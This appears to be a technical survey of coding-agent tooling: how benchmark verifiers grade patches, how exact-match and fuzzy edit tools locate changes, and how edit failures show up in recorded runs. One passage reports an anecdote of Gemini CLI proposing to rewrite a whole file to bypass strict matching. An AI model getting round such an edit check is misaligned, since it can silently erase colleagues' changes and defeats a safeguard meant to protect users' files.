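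Dan and colleagues give an example from the open-source project flipt. The task was to replace an old setting with a new configuration format, and every correct solution had to update a sample file called `advanced.yml`. The hidden test patch changed that file too. The old verifier restored the test code but left `advanced.yml` as the agent had edited it, so the test patch failed and the run scored zero. Under the new verifier, the agent's same patch passed.

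Before applying the test patch, the V2 verifier restores every file the patch touches, which avoids the collision. It also restores other test data the agent modified, with exceptions for six reference solutions that legitimately change such files. Finally, it removes any test files the agent wrote that clash with hidden ones.

Two further steps clean up after the agent's commands. The verifier deletes lock files left by interrupted git commands, because those files could block later commands. It also deletes Python's compiled copies of source files. Python normally checks a source file's size and timestamp to decide whether the compiled copy is out of date. In some runs, an agent had stashed and restored its changes, leaving both values unchanged, so the verifier loaded the old code instead of the fix.

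If the agent is still working after 2,940 of its 3,000 seconds, the scaffold stops it. The evaluation harness saves the staged `git diff`, applies it to a fresh container built from the original task image, and runs the verifier there. If the patch doesn't apply directly, git tries a three-way merge, which uses the original version of a file to reconcile two sets of changes.

The harness also grades the agent's own container. If that grade differs from the clean container's, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and uses the majority of the three clean grades. This reduces the effect of tests that pass or fail by chance. During the agent's run, the container can reach only the model's server, but the network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download libraries while their tests run.

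To check the whole setup, Dan and colleagues ran each of the 642 tasks with its reference solution and again with an empty patch. Every reference solution passed and every empty patch failed. This rules out tasks that nobody could pass and tasks that reward doing nothing, but it doesn't prove that the verifier accepts every correct solution.

### Grading the patch or grading the container

Grading in the agent's own container is simpler. The evaluation harness needs no second container, and nothing can be lost between the agent's files and the tests. If the fix needs a library that the agent installed, that library is still there when the tests run. But the tests can also pass because of changes outside the patch, which a maintainer who merged the patch would not receive.

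Grading in place can also penalise correct work. Dan and colleagues graded this way when they compared three scaffolds, and 13 runs failed because the agent had rebuilt a compiled module with one copy of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) and the grader used another. A clean container would probably have prevented these crashes, as long as the patch didn't include the rebuilt module.

Grading the patch is closer to how software projects work, since a maintainer also receives a set of changes and tries them on a clean copy. The patch is also a small text file that researchers can keep, so if they later find a fault in the verifier, as with flipt, they can grade the old patches again without paying for new runs. AISBench generates patches in one task and grades them in another. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation for a system that trains agents, describes a setting for grading in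 a fresh container. The choice also matters during training, because the model learns from the grade.

The drawback is that the patch has to contain everything the fix needs. This is reasonable for most bug fixes, but if a solution requires a new library or a rebuilt component, the grader has to install it after applying the patch.

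## Editing by exact text match

In 2024, SWE-agent's editor used line numbers to locate edits. Claude Code, OpenHands and many other scaffolds now offer an editor that uses text instead. The model quotes the passage to change, character for character, and supplies a replacement. The quoted passage is the edit's anchor, which is whatever marks where an edit applies.

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a standard version with four commands. `view` displays a file with numbered lines, `create` writes a whole file, `insert` adds text after a given line number, and `str_replace` replaces one piece of text, `old_str`, with another, `new_str`. The scaffold's developer writes the code behind these commands, and Anthropic supplies a sample. The function below follows the same logic, with an added option to replace every occurrence:

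```python
def replace_text(content, old, new, replace_all=False):
    count = content.count(old)
    if count == 0:
        return "Error: no match"
    if count > 1 and not replace_all:
        return f"Error: {count} matches, add more context"
    return content.replace(old, new)
```

The search text `if quantity > 10:` appears twice in the web shop's `pricing.py`, so the editor rejects the edit. Including the line above in the search text narrows it to one match, while leaving out the spaces results in no matches. The editor returns a different message in each of these three cases, whereas `sed` prints no message in any of them.

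Anthropic's tool has no option to replace every occurrence of a string. To rename a variable that occurs twelve times, the model needs twelve calls with twelve different anchors, unless it rewrites the file or uses the shell. Claude Code's editor does have such an option, `replace_all`, which would break the shipping rule in the web shop just as `sed` did.

The check has two gaps. Python's `count` ignores overlapping matches, so in the list `[0, 0, 0]` the anchor `0, 0` counts as unique although it matches in two places. The editor also never examines the new text. Anthropic therefore suggests backing up a file before an edit and checking its syntax or running tests afterwards. Backups have mattered more since April 2025, when Anthropic removed the tool's undo command.

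### Reading the file first

Many scaffolds refuse an edit unless the model has read the file. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) records every read during a session. It rejects an edit to an existing file if the model hasn't read the whole file, or if something outside the session has changed the file since the model read it. A successful edit updates the record, so the model can edit the file again without rereading it.

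The rule is meant to stop a model from editing a file from memory, perhaps of its training data or of a much earlier part of the conversation. Exact matching already catches many of these attempts, because misremembered text seldom occurs in the file. The rule adds protection when a short anchor happens to match but the model wrote the edit for different surrounding code. However, it also means the model has to read the whole file into its context window, even for a one-line fix in a very long file.

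According to Anthropic, Claude Code always requires Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models to read a file before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if reading it wouldn't require the user's permission. Viewing a file with a plain `cat` or `grep` command also counts as a read, but a read that Claude Code cut short does not.

### Five hard cases

A tab can look exactly like a run of spaces. In a Makefile, which lists commands for building or testing a project, each command normally has to begin with a tab:

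```make
test:
	pytest shop/tests
```

If the model quotes both lines but puts four spaces before `pytest`, the editor finds no match. Quoting only `pytest shop/tests` would work, because the quoted text can start in the middle of a line. But if the replacement adds a second command indented with spaces, the edit succeeds and `make` stops with an error.

An anchor can match even when the indentation at its start is wrong. Suppose the model quotes line 43 of `pricing.py`, `rate = 0.0`, with three leading spaces instead of four. The editor finds that text inside the line and leaves the extra space in place. If the replacement begins with the correct four spaces, the line ends up with five, and Python can't load the file.

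Line numbers copied from a file viewer can make a match fail. Anthropic's viewer puts a number, a colon and a space before each line, so line 44 appears as `44:     if quantity > 10:`. An anchor that includes `44:` doesn't occur in the file, and neither does one that drops the number and colon but keeps the extra space. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a tool description with an instruction to strip the prefix, which in that tool is a line number and a tab. If the file is indented with tabs, the model has to drop the first tab and keep the next one. Claude Code automatically removes copied prefixes before it searches, according to the blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*.

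Quotation marks also come in curly and straight versions that people read as the same character. If the shop's banner says "We’ll ship it free" with a curly apostrophe and the model writes a straight one, the search finds no match. According to the same blog post, when the exact search fails, Claude Code searches again, treating curly and straight marks as equal, then converts the marks in the new text to the file's style. This is a narrow form of tolerant matching, in which an editor accepts an anchor that is similar but not identical to the file's text.

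A file can also change between the read and the edit, for example when the agent runs a code formatter or a colleague saves a change. If the quoted passage has changed, the edit fails and the model has to read the file again. If only other parts of the file have changed, the passage still matches and the edit succeeds, which is usually, but not always, harmless. Suppose the model adds a line that subtracts the discount from the total, but a colleague has just added the same line further down. The edit still succeeds, and the code now applies the discount twice.

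Scaffolds that reject stale reads would catch this, but they also reject edits after harmless changes. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a check that compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read, once before the tool asks the user for permission and again just before it writes. Backup services and antivirus programs can change the modification time without changing the text, so after a full read the check also compares the contents. Under the looser rule in Anthropic's current documentation, an edit to a changed file can go ahead if its anchor still matches exactly and unambiguously, and the result mentions the other changes so that the model can read the file again.

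Repeated blocks are harder to edit than the repeated line in `pricing.py`. If two 15-line functions differ only in their names, any anchor that leaves out the name matches twice. To change the last line of one function, the model has to quote everything from the name to that line. An editor that accepts only short anchors would make this edit impossible.

### How anchor length affects the risk

These cases suggest a general argument against exact matching. Language models produce text one token at a time, and any token can be wrong, so they sometimes miscopy the old code. Because the editor accepts only an identical match, it will then reject the edit even if the new code is correct.

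If copying errors were independent, with probability *ε* per token, a model would copy an anchor of *T* tokens perfectly with probability (1 − *ε*)^*T*. At *ε* = 0.1%, it would make an error in about 2% of 20-token anchors and about 18% of 200-token anchors.

On these numbers, a model should quote as little as possible, but a shorter anchor is more likely to appear more than once in the file. Even if 200-token anchors were always unique, 20-token anchors would be the better choice as long as fewer than about 16% of them were ambiguous. The share of ambiguous short anchors is well below that limit in ordinary code but much closer to it in repetitive code, such as a long table of settings.

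The formula assumes that each token is equally likely to be wrong, whatever happened before it. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related assumption in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave 11 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. At 100 numbers, 41% of the 2,200 runs were perfect, but none were at 300 or 500.

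A fixed error rate can't produce that drop. One model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers correctly in every run, around 20,000 numbers without a mistake. If its error rate had stayed the same, most of its 300-number runs would have been perfect too. Instead, it reproduced only 74% of those numbers on average. A limit on output length may have cut some runs short, but a quarter of gpt-oss-20b's 300-number runs contained none of the numbers, even though its median run contained 214.

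Repetition affects copying accuracy, as length does. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols. They made each string by repeating a short block until it was 1,000 symbols long, then flipping some symbols at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left intact. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5, which returned 112 empty answers in a copying test, all on repetitive strings and none on random ones.

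Wen and colleagues suggest that a model often copies by finding an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and continuing from there. When several passages look alike, it can continue from the wrong one. If this also happens with code, the calculation above is too optimistic for repetitive files, where a model needs a longer anchor to make it unique and is also more likely to misquote it.

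Both experiments test copying much more harshly than most edits do. A list of 100 such numbers is thousands of characters long and has no grammar to guide the model, whereas an anchor is usually a few lines of ordinary code. The experiments show that copying errors tend to cluster in particular runs and kinds of text, but they don't give an error rate for edits.

The advice about anchor length changes if copying errors cluster in a few edits. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1% per token, but all the errors fall in 1% of edits, where the model gets one token in ten wrong. Then 200-token anchors fail about 1% of the time instead of 18%, and 20-token anchors fail about 0.9% of the time. Shortening the anchor would gain almost nothing, because even a 20-token anchor will probably contain an error in those edits.

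A retry may also help less than the formula implies, because the cause of the first error often remains. SWE-agent's runs used a different editor but are consistent with this, since an edit was much less likely to succeed after one rejection.

Another approach is to make the copying itself more reliable. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) proposes a decoder, the program that turns a model's predictions into text, with a separate copying mechanism. It decides when to copy from the input and where to stop, so the model doesn't have to regenerate a long passage token by token. Most scaffold developers can't change the decoder, so they rely on instructions. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that analyses agents' runs and automatically revises tool descriptions. The system rewrote the edit description of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The new description instructs the model to reread the file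 after a failed match and copy the exact bytes, including whitespace and line endings.

### Failed edits in recorded runs

Agent trajectories can show how often exact matching fails in practice. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,000 trajectories from SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4, all now superseded. The researchers inspected a sample by hand, defined recurring kinds of wasted effort, and then searched all the runs for them automatically.

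Three of the categories come from the replacement algorithm. StrNotFound means the old text doesn't occur in the file, AmbiguousTarget means it occurs more than once, and NoEffectEdit means the old and new texts are identical. A fourth, UnresolvedRetry, covers several consecutive failed edits to the same file with no later success.

All of these patterns also occurred in solved runs, but they were more common in unsolved ones, especially StrNotFound. This doesn't show that failed edits caused tasks to go unsolved, because a hard task leads to a longer run with more edits, which gives the agent more chances both to misquote the file and to get the fix wrong. Weaker models had more editing failures than Claude Sonnet 4.

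A refused edit uses one step, but repeated refusals can exhaust an agent's budget. In one run, SWE-agent with Devstral Small called `str_replace` on a file named `utils.py` 183 times without success, until it reached the $2 cost limit.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that detects loops, long periods without progress, and departures from the expected order of work. When it finds a loop, it removes the latest step from the history and prompts the model to choose a different one. They tested it on 86 tasks that had repeatedly gone wrong in these ways. For Devstral Small, the average run fell from 99.5 steps to 39.6, and the resolve rate rose from 10.9% to 17.8%. The test doesn't isolate failed edits, and the gain in resolve rate may be overstated because, without the monitor, a task counted as resolved only if it was solved in every repeated run that showed the problem.

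*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) studied newer models on Java work. Each agent completed 32 sessions with a simulated user, and another language model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the transcripts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11 of the 32 reviews of tool use noted unstable editing. The causes included speculative changes, old text that no longer matched the file, and code that referred to missing libraries. Only the outdated text is clearly a matching problem, and the reviews don't report what share of the unstable editing it caused.

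In the study's logs, 153 of Gemini's 194 edit calls succeeded (79%), as did all 243 of its calls to read a file. With the same scaffold, the success rate for edits was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for Claude Opus 4.7. The editor applied the same matching rules to every model, so strict matching alone can't explain the failures. The scaffold also mattered, since 93% of Haiku's edits succeeded in Claude Code.

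None of these figures reveals how a failed anchor differed from the file. Liu and colleagues attribute StrNotFound mainly to formatting and small differences in text, and *CODESTRUCT* likewise names formatting and whitespace as the typical causes. Neither reports how many failures had each cause. nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, did count them, on a much smaller scale. The developer made small faults in existing Python, TypeScript and Rust code, such as a deleted statement or a flipped true/false value, and gave three models one attempt at each repair. The purpose was to compare edit formats, but the traces from the exact-match editor include 114 successful edits and 20 failures:

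| What was wrong with the old text | Failed edits |
|---|---|
| Trailing whitespace | 1 |
| Line numbers included | about 8 |
| Invented content | about 11 |

In this sample, "models copy imperfectly" covers three different problems. Only the whitespace failure is the kind of slip the 0.1% calculation describes. In the line-number cases, the model may have copied the viewer's output perfectly instead of the file's text. A viewer without line numbers, or an editor that strips them, would probably prevent most of these failures without loosening the match. In the remaining cases, the model wasn't really copying, because the text it quoted didn't exist.

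Exact matching therefore blocked a correct change in at most nine of the 20 failures. The other eleven edits were rightly rejected. When a model invents the old code, its edit is probably based on wrong assumptions about what it is changing, and an editor that changed a similar passage instead could do serious damage.

Twenty failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and nwyin warns against reading much into them. With one slip in 20, the true share could plausibly be as high as a quarter. The model gpt-4.1-mini scored lower in every language than the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5, so it may have produced most of the failures. The models also made single attempts at small repairs, which left little time for a file to change after the model read it. The traces would therefore not show the outdated anchors that AgentLens found in longer sessions.

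A larger study could settle this with existing data. Researchers could take the failed replacements from thousands of stored runs and measure how far each anchor was from the closest passage in its file. If most anchors were off by one or two characters, the usual explanation would be right. If most either matched except for the line numbers or resembled nothing in the file, developers would gain more from fixing the viewer and making the model reread the file than from allowing inexact matches.

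## Refused edits and silently wrong edits

An edit can succeed, fail cleanly or fail silently. A successful edit makes the intended change in the right place. A clean failure changes nothing and returns an error, so the model can try again. A silent failure changes the file incorrectly, but the tool reports success. Althoubi uses these three outcomes to compare ways of specifying where an edit should go.

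In the web shop, suppose the agent has read `pricing.py` and wants to raise the 5% discount on line 45 to 6%. Before the edit arrives, a colleague removes two unused imports from the top of the file and corrects the comparison from `>` to `>=`. Everything below the imports moves up two lines:

```
42      if quantity >= 10:
43          rate = 0.05
44      if quantity >= 100:
45          rate = 0.10
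```

If the model quoted the old lines 44 and 45, the editor finds no `if quantity > 10:` followed by `rate = 0.05`, so it rejects the edit. The model rereads the file, finds the colleague's correction and sends a new edit. If the model instead asked to replace line 45 with `rate = 0.06`, the editor overwrites the discount for orders of 100 or more. The file is still valid Python and the tool reports success, but those orders now get 6% off instead of 10%, and the smaller ones still get 5%.

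If the colleague had only removed the imports, the quoted text would still have matched, and the edit would have reached the right lines. Quoted text specifies where to make the edit, as a line number does, but it also lets the tool check that the file still contains what the model read.

### Whether strictness is a defect or a safeguard

Strict matching rejects good edits over small slips, and some models then retry until their budget runs out. A model may also work around the editor in a less safe way. Reece (2025) describes Gemini CLI looping over changes to CSS files until the model proposed to read the file, remove the unwanted block and write everything back, to "bypass the strict matching issues". Rewriting the file this way skips the check and would erase anything a colleague had changed since the model read it. This is one anecdote about a lightweight free model, but any model whose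 edits keep being rejected might try the same workaround.

The argument for strict editing tools is that a refusal arrives at once, while the model is still working on that passage. A silently wrong edit may surface forty steps later as a failing test in code outside the intended edit, or not at all if no test covers it. Althoubi points out that undoing changes after an error doesn't help, because a silent failure produces no error. A second model that reviews the edits might also miss it.

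Each argument is sound for a different kind of mistake. Refusing an edit because it dropped a trailing space is a nuisance, but refusing one that quotes invented code protects the file. A looser editor is worth having if it can accept the first kind of edit and still refuse the second.

### An experiment with the right answer fixed in advance

Althoubi measured how well several editors manage this. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 real Python files, and Althoubi wrote the correct final version of each file before running any editor. Althoubi expressed each edit in several formats and disturbed only the information about its location, for instance by changing the indentation or by inserting or deleting lines above the target. The new code was always right, so an incorrect result could only come from putting it in the wrong place. Althoubi ran 23,040 trials.

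Three of the editors work from quoted text. Besides exact matching, Althoubi tested whitespace-normalised matching, which ignores differences in spacing, and fuzzy matching, which accepts a passage whose similarity to the quotation exceeds a threshold. Without any disturbance, all three placed every edit correctly, as did line ranges and unified diffs (patches like the one in the first section). With disturbances, the results were very different:

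| How the edit says where it goes | Correct | Refused | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Whitespace-normalised match | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Fuzzy match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, applied by GNU `patch` | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Refusals are the remainder after subtracting the other two columns. Even without a disturbance, 12.7% of edits that named a whole function replaced the wrong function because it had the same name.

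The rows don't all involve the same disturbances. Moving code down a line makes a line range wrong but leaves a quotation intact, while changing the indentation can break a quotation. The 17.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often exact edits succeed in real use. The table is better evidence of how each format fails once its location information is wrong. Line ranges almost never produced an error, and fuzzy matching never did.

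Whether fuzzy matching is worth its 2.3% rate of silent failures depends on how many steps each one takes to find and repair. If that number is *k* and a refusal adds one step, exact matching adds an average of 0.824 steps per disturbed edit and fuzzy matching adds 0.023*k*, so fuzzy matching is better when *k* is below about 36. An agent that runs a thorough test suite after every edit may well stay below that, but an unattended agent in a poorly tested project may not. The exact threshold depends on Althoubi's artificial mix of disturbances and assumes that the first retry succeeds.

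When one edit covers several places in a file, each piece has a shorter anchor, which resembles more passages. The silent failure rate of fuzzy matching rose to 39.3% on these edits, while exact matching, whitespace-normalised matching and unified diffs stayed at zero. Even if exact matching refused every such edit, fuzzy matching would be the better choice only if a silent failure were less than about 2.5 times as harmful as a refusal.

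The zeros also depend on the editors refusing an edit when its anchor matches more than one place. When Althoubi let them take the first match instead, exact matching put 2.0% of the edits in the wrong place and whitespace-normalised matching 2.3%. A test on 55 edits to `requests`, a widely used Python library, gave similar results to the main benchmark, with silent failure rates of 2.5% for fuzzy matching and 100% for line ranges.

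Exact matching can still silently change the wrong line. These disturbances would hardly reveal that failure, because shifting and re-indenting code doesn't change its wording. Suppose the model sends the one-line anchor `if quantity > 10:` to fix the discount, but a colleague has already fixed it. The anchor now matches only the shipping rule, so the editor accepts it as unique and changes a line that was correct.

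Althoubi's experiment provides very little evidence about real models. Only nine of the edits came from a model, an unspecified version of Claude, and all nine were valid, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents meet these situations. All the code was also in Python. Edits addressed by line do cause damage in actual use. *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a user's report on Google's AI developer forum, describes an edit meant for lines 264 to 275 of a long Japanese document that landed at line 98 and overwrote another section. An edit that lands so far from its target suggests a fault in the tool, though, and not just an outdated line number.

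### Robust-Apply

Althoubi's remedy is an algorithm called Robust-Apply, which accepts an inexact match only when it has no close rival. With the settings from the experiment, it works like this:

```
if the anchor is smaller than 2:                          refuse
look for an exact match, then a whitespace-normalised one
if there is exactly one such match:                       apply the edit there
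find the two passages most similar to the anchor
if the best scores at least 0.90
   and leads the second by at least 0.20:                 apply the edit there
otherwise:                                                refuse
```

The first line rejects anchors too short to identify a place. Length is presumably measured in lines, which would rule out the one-line anchor that matched the shipping rule. The next two lines handle the ordinary case, where the quotation matches only one place, either exactly or except for spacing.

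If an anchor contains a typo but scores 0.95 against one passage and no more than 0.60 against any other, the algorithm applies the edit. If the file contains two near-identical functions, a misquoted anchor might score 0.95 against one and 0.93 against the other. The algorithm then refuses the edit because the best match leads by only 0.02. It also refuses when the anchor matches a passage that occurs twice word for word, since both copies tie at 1.0.

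In 8,320 trials, including edits in several places and edits to the `requests` code, Robust-Apply made one silent error (0.01%). It happened because GNU `patch`, which carries out the inexact edits, was allowed to ignore some surrounding lines and put a change in the wrong position. The low error rate doesn't depend on finely chosen settings, since silent errors never exceeded 0.05% with similarity floors from 0.85 to 0.95 and leads from 0.10 to 0.30.

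The drawback is that Robust-Apply refuses many edits. On disturbed edits to a single place, it made 51% of the changes, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching. It refused every edit that fuzzy matching had silently misplaced, but also many that fuzzy matching had placed correctly. Plain whitespace-normalised matching made 57.1% of the changes with no silent errors, so Robust-Apply's extra steps had no visible advantage on quoted text, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same trials. Althoubi, too, recommends exact or whitespace-normalised matching as the simplest safe default, and fuzzy matching only where tests or a reviewer will catch a wrong edit.

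### Tolerant matching in working products

Commercial and open-source scaffolds have settled on very different degrees of tolerance. Barbaste and colleagues compared the editors of their eleven systems as of July 2026. Eight of them offer an editor that works from quoted text:

| System | How it matches the quoted text | If nothing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Exact and unique | Error with context |
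| OpenHands | Exact and unique | Error |
| Mistral Vibe | Exact and unique, or all occurrences | Error |
| Pi | Exact, then with Unicode and whitespace normalised | Error that asks for a unique anchor |
| Aider | Exact, then fuzzy | Suggests similar lines |
| Gemini CLI | Exact, whitespace-flexible, pattern-based, then fuzzy | A model call repairs the edit |
| OpenCode | Nine matchers in turn | Error |
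| Hermes | Nine matchers in turn | Suggests the closest lines; after three failures, steers the model to rewrite the file |

Several of these products use more than one format, and in OpenCode the format depends on the model. The Claude Code entry, based on source code that circulated in March 2026, leaves out small exceptions such as the one for curly quotation marks.

Pi's editor tolerates only the copying slips that its developers listed in advance, such as curly quotation marks and trailing spaces. It has no similarity score, so it never accepts a wrong variable name as a near match. After finding the passage, it applies the change to the original text, so untouched lines keep their exact spacing. Claude Code treats line endings similarly. As *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* explains, it converts Windows line endings to the Unix form for the search and restores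 them when it writes the file.

**OpenCode** goes much further. Its source code tries nine matchers in this order:

1. The exact text.
2. The same lines, ignoring spaces at the start and end of each.
3. A block whose first and last lines match, with a similarity score for the lines between them.
4. The same text with every run of whitespace reduced to one space.
5. The same block at a different overall indentation.
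6. The text after converting escape codes, such as a written-out `\n`, into the characters they stand for.
7. The text without the whitespace around it.
8. A block of the same length whose first and last lines match, along with at least half of the lines between them.
9. The exact text again, for replacing every occurrence.

The third matcher is the dangerous one, and it runs before several stricter ones. In one copy of OpenCode's source, the matcher's similarity threshold is 0 when it finds only one candidate, so the middle lines don't have to resemble the quoted text at all. The candidate can also be much longer than the quoted text.

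Suppose the model quotes `bulk_discount` from its `def` line to a final `return rate`, but the function actually ends with `return round(rate, 2)`, and the next `return rate` is the last line of the shipping function below it. The matcher selects both functions, and the edit replaces them with a new `bulk_discount`. The file is still valid Python, so the error report that OpenCode attaches to its result may well be empty. The release that Barbaste and colleagues examined would probably prevent this, because it had a threshold of 0.65 and a guard against disproportionately large matches.

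The same copy also weakens the uniqueness rule. When a matcher finds two places, the code passes the edit to the next matcher instead of stopping. Suppose a JavaScript file contains `if (quantity > 10) {` twice, once indented by four spaces and once by eight. If the model quotes the line with four spaces, that text occurs inside both lines, so an exact-match editor would refuse the edit. OpenCode's second matcher then tries each whole line as a candidate. The four-space version is still ambiguous, but the eight-space version occurs only once, so the edit goes there, even though the model quoted the other line exactly.

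According to OpenCode's tool description, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. But Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reads, so this rule is not enforced.

**Hermes** has a similar chain of nine matchers, and a comment in its source credits OpenCode as the inspiration. It tries the block comparison near the end, after the stricter matchers, and requires a similarity of 0.50 or 0.70. Even a match in the right place can damage the text. In an earlier bug, the whitespace-tolerant matcher also took the space after the matched passage, which could run two words together. Nous Research wrote a regression test to keep this bug from returning.

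**Gemini CLI** falls back on a language model when all its matchers fail. The agent's model supplies a short instruction with each edit, describing its purpose. The scaffold sends this instruction, the old text and the new text to a model, which returns a corrected pair. This can repair mistakes that similarity scores can't, such as old text that mixes up two versions of a function. But it requires another model call, and if the old text was made up, the correction is based on a guess about which code to replace.

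Its developers have had to limit this tolerance. A change by Mullen (2025) stopped the automatic correction when the old text occurs more than once, because rewording the text can't determine which occurrence to edit. Yash1927 (2026), in *fix(core): stop replace from editing the wrong similar block*, reported that the approximate matchers could still change the wrong one of two similar blocks. The proposed fix makes the whitespace-flexible and pattern-based matchers refuse an edit with several matches unless the model has specified that all of them should change.

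For the fuzzy matcher, the proposal also requires important names, such as function names, to agree. Similarity scores generally do a poor job of separating functions that differ only in their names, because the text is nearly identical character by character even though the name identifies which function the model wants.

**Aider** concentrates on indentation. Before it compares the texts, a component called RelativeIndenter replaces each line's indentation with the change from the line before. Suppose the file contains these lines inside a function:

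```python
    if quantity >= 100:
        rate = 0.10
```

If the model leaves out the four leading spaces on each line it quotes, every line has the wrong indentation. In relative form, where each line's indentation is measured from the line before it, the second line is four spaces further in than the first in both versions, so only the first line can differ. After the edit, Aider converts the text back to ordinary indentation, which also gives the new lines the right depth. It combines this with fuzzy matching from the diff-match-patch library, at a threshold of 0.95. This is a loose setting, because on that library's scale 0 means a perfect match is required and 1 is very loose.

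Between April and July 2026, **Mistral Vibe**'s developers replaced its search-and-replace tool with a stricter one that requires an exact, unique match, like Claude Code's. Barbaste and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stronger models need tolerant tools less. They recommend exact matching for the strongest models and a fuzzy cascade for weaker ones.

That explanation is inferred from source code, which shows what the developers changed but not why. The researchers didn't run the systems, so they have no edit success rates from before and after the change. Imitation would explain the change equally well, since the same study documents several products copying features from Claude Code. The change was also smaller than it first appears, because Mistral Vibe replaced one strict editor with another. The old tool computed similarity scores only to suggest the closest passage in its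 error messages, and it never applied a fuzzy edit.

The AgentLens logs support the general idea better. In them, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed many edits and Claude Opus 4.7 failed none with the same editor. A tolerant editor could have applied some of Haiku's failed edits, but for Opus it would have added risk without any benefit.

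## Patches, whole-file rewrites and tagged lines

Tolerant matching accepts a quotation with mistakes in it. A developer can also reduce mistakes by choosing an edit format that has the model quote less text, or text that is easier to copy.

### One change in five formats

Take the web shop's fix again, which changes `>` to `>=` on line 44 of `pricing.py`, and suppose the file has 120 lines. With exact replacement, the model has to quote two lines, because `if quantity > 10:` also occurs on line 71:

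```json
{"path": "shop/pricing.py",
 "old_text": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity > 10:",
 "new_text": "    rate = 0.0\n    if quantity >= 10:"}
```

A unified diff, the standard patch format, adds line numbers and more of the surrounding code:

```diff
--- a/shop/pricing.py
+++ b/shop/pricing.py
@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@
 def bulk_discount(quantity):
     """Return the discount rate for an order."""
     rate = 0.0
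-    if quantity > 10:
+    if quantity >= 10:
         rate = 0.05
     if quantity >= 100:
         rate = 0.10
```

OpenAI's `apply_patch` format looks similar but has no line numbers:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: shop/pricing.py
@@ def bulk_discount(quantity):
-    if quantity > 10:
+    if quantity >= 10:
*** End Patch
```

In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes out all 120 lines, 119 of them unchanged.

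The fifth format depends on the file viewer, which labels each line with its number and a tag. The tag is a short code that a hash function calculates from the line's text, so a line usually gets a new tag when its text changes:

```
43:7c|    rate = 0.0
44:e1|    if quantity > 10:
```

The model then refers to the line by its label and writes only the new text:

```json
{"path": "shop/pricing.py", "replace": "44:e1",
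 "new_text": "    if quantity >= 10:"}
```

| Format | What the model must reproduce | How the tool finds the place | Lines of code and markers written | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | 2 lines | The quoted text | 4 | Miscopied or repeated text |
| Unified diff | 7 lines | Line number, then context | 11 | Wrong counts, miscopied context |
| `apply_patch` | 1 line and the function's name | Function name, then the quoted lines | 6 | Miscopied or repeated text, malformed markers |
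| Whole file | 119 lines | No search needed | 120 | Lost or altered code elsewhere |
| Tagged lines | 1 label | Line number and tag | 1, plus the label | A miscopied label, a line that has changed |

How much the model has to write depends on the edit. To delete a 60-line function, it has to write out all 60 lines in the first three formats, but with tags it can name just the first and last lines. To create a new file, it has to write the full text in every format.

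A whole-file rewrite never fails to match, because the tool doesn't search for anything. But the model can damage the other 119 lines by leaving out the shipping function or overwriting a colleague's correction, and the tool will still report success.

### Hunk headers and context lines

The model has to get four numbers right in the header `@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@`. The seven lines are the changed line and three lines of context on each side. If the fix also added a one-line comment above the comparison, the new version would have eight lines there and the header would read `@@ -41,7 +41,8 @@`. Any later hunk in the file would start one line further down in the new version. The model has to write these counts before the lines they describe, and a wrong count can make the whole patch unreadable.

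Programs that apply diffs can correct a wrong starting line. GNU `patch` first tries the given line number, adjusted by the distance the previous hunk moved. If the context isn't there, it searches forward and backward for a place where all the context lines match. If a colleague has deleted two imports at the top of `pricing.py`, the hunk still applies correctly, two lines higher.

If no place matches completely, `patch` searches again, ignoring the outermost context line on each side, then the outermost two. This tolerance is called fuzz. According to the DragonFly BSD manual page, the default limit is 2, and more fuzz makes a faulty patch more likely. With the usual three lines of context, a fuzz of 2 leaves only one line on each side to identify the place. In the web shop, `rate = 0.0` would still distinguish the discount from the shipping rule, but in a long table of similar settings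 the remaining lines may fit several places.

### How `apply_patch` differs from a standard diff

OpenAI's V4A format doesn't require the model to calculate the numbers in hunk headers. *The V4A Diff Format* (2026) gives two reasons for the design: absolute line numbers break easily, and rewriting a whole file for a one-line change wastes tokens. The @ signs, which enclose line numbers in a standard diff, instead introduce the name of the class or function that contains the change. The model can also add one to three unchanged lines above and below the change, according to instructions reproduced in *Responses API Patches function*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

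The name is optional too. The documentation page *apply patch* gives an example with a bare `@@`, one removed line and one added line. In the web shop, the only anchor in a patch like this would be `if quantity > 10:`, which occurs twice. A tool that took the first match would change line 44, which happens to be correct. If the model sent the same patch to change the shipping rule on line 71, the tool would change the discount instead.

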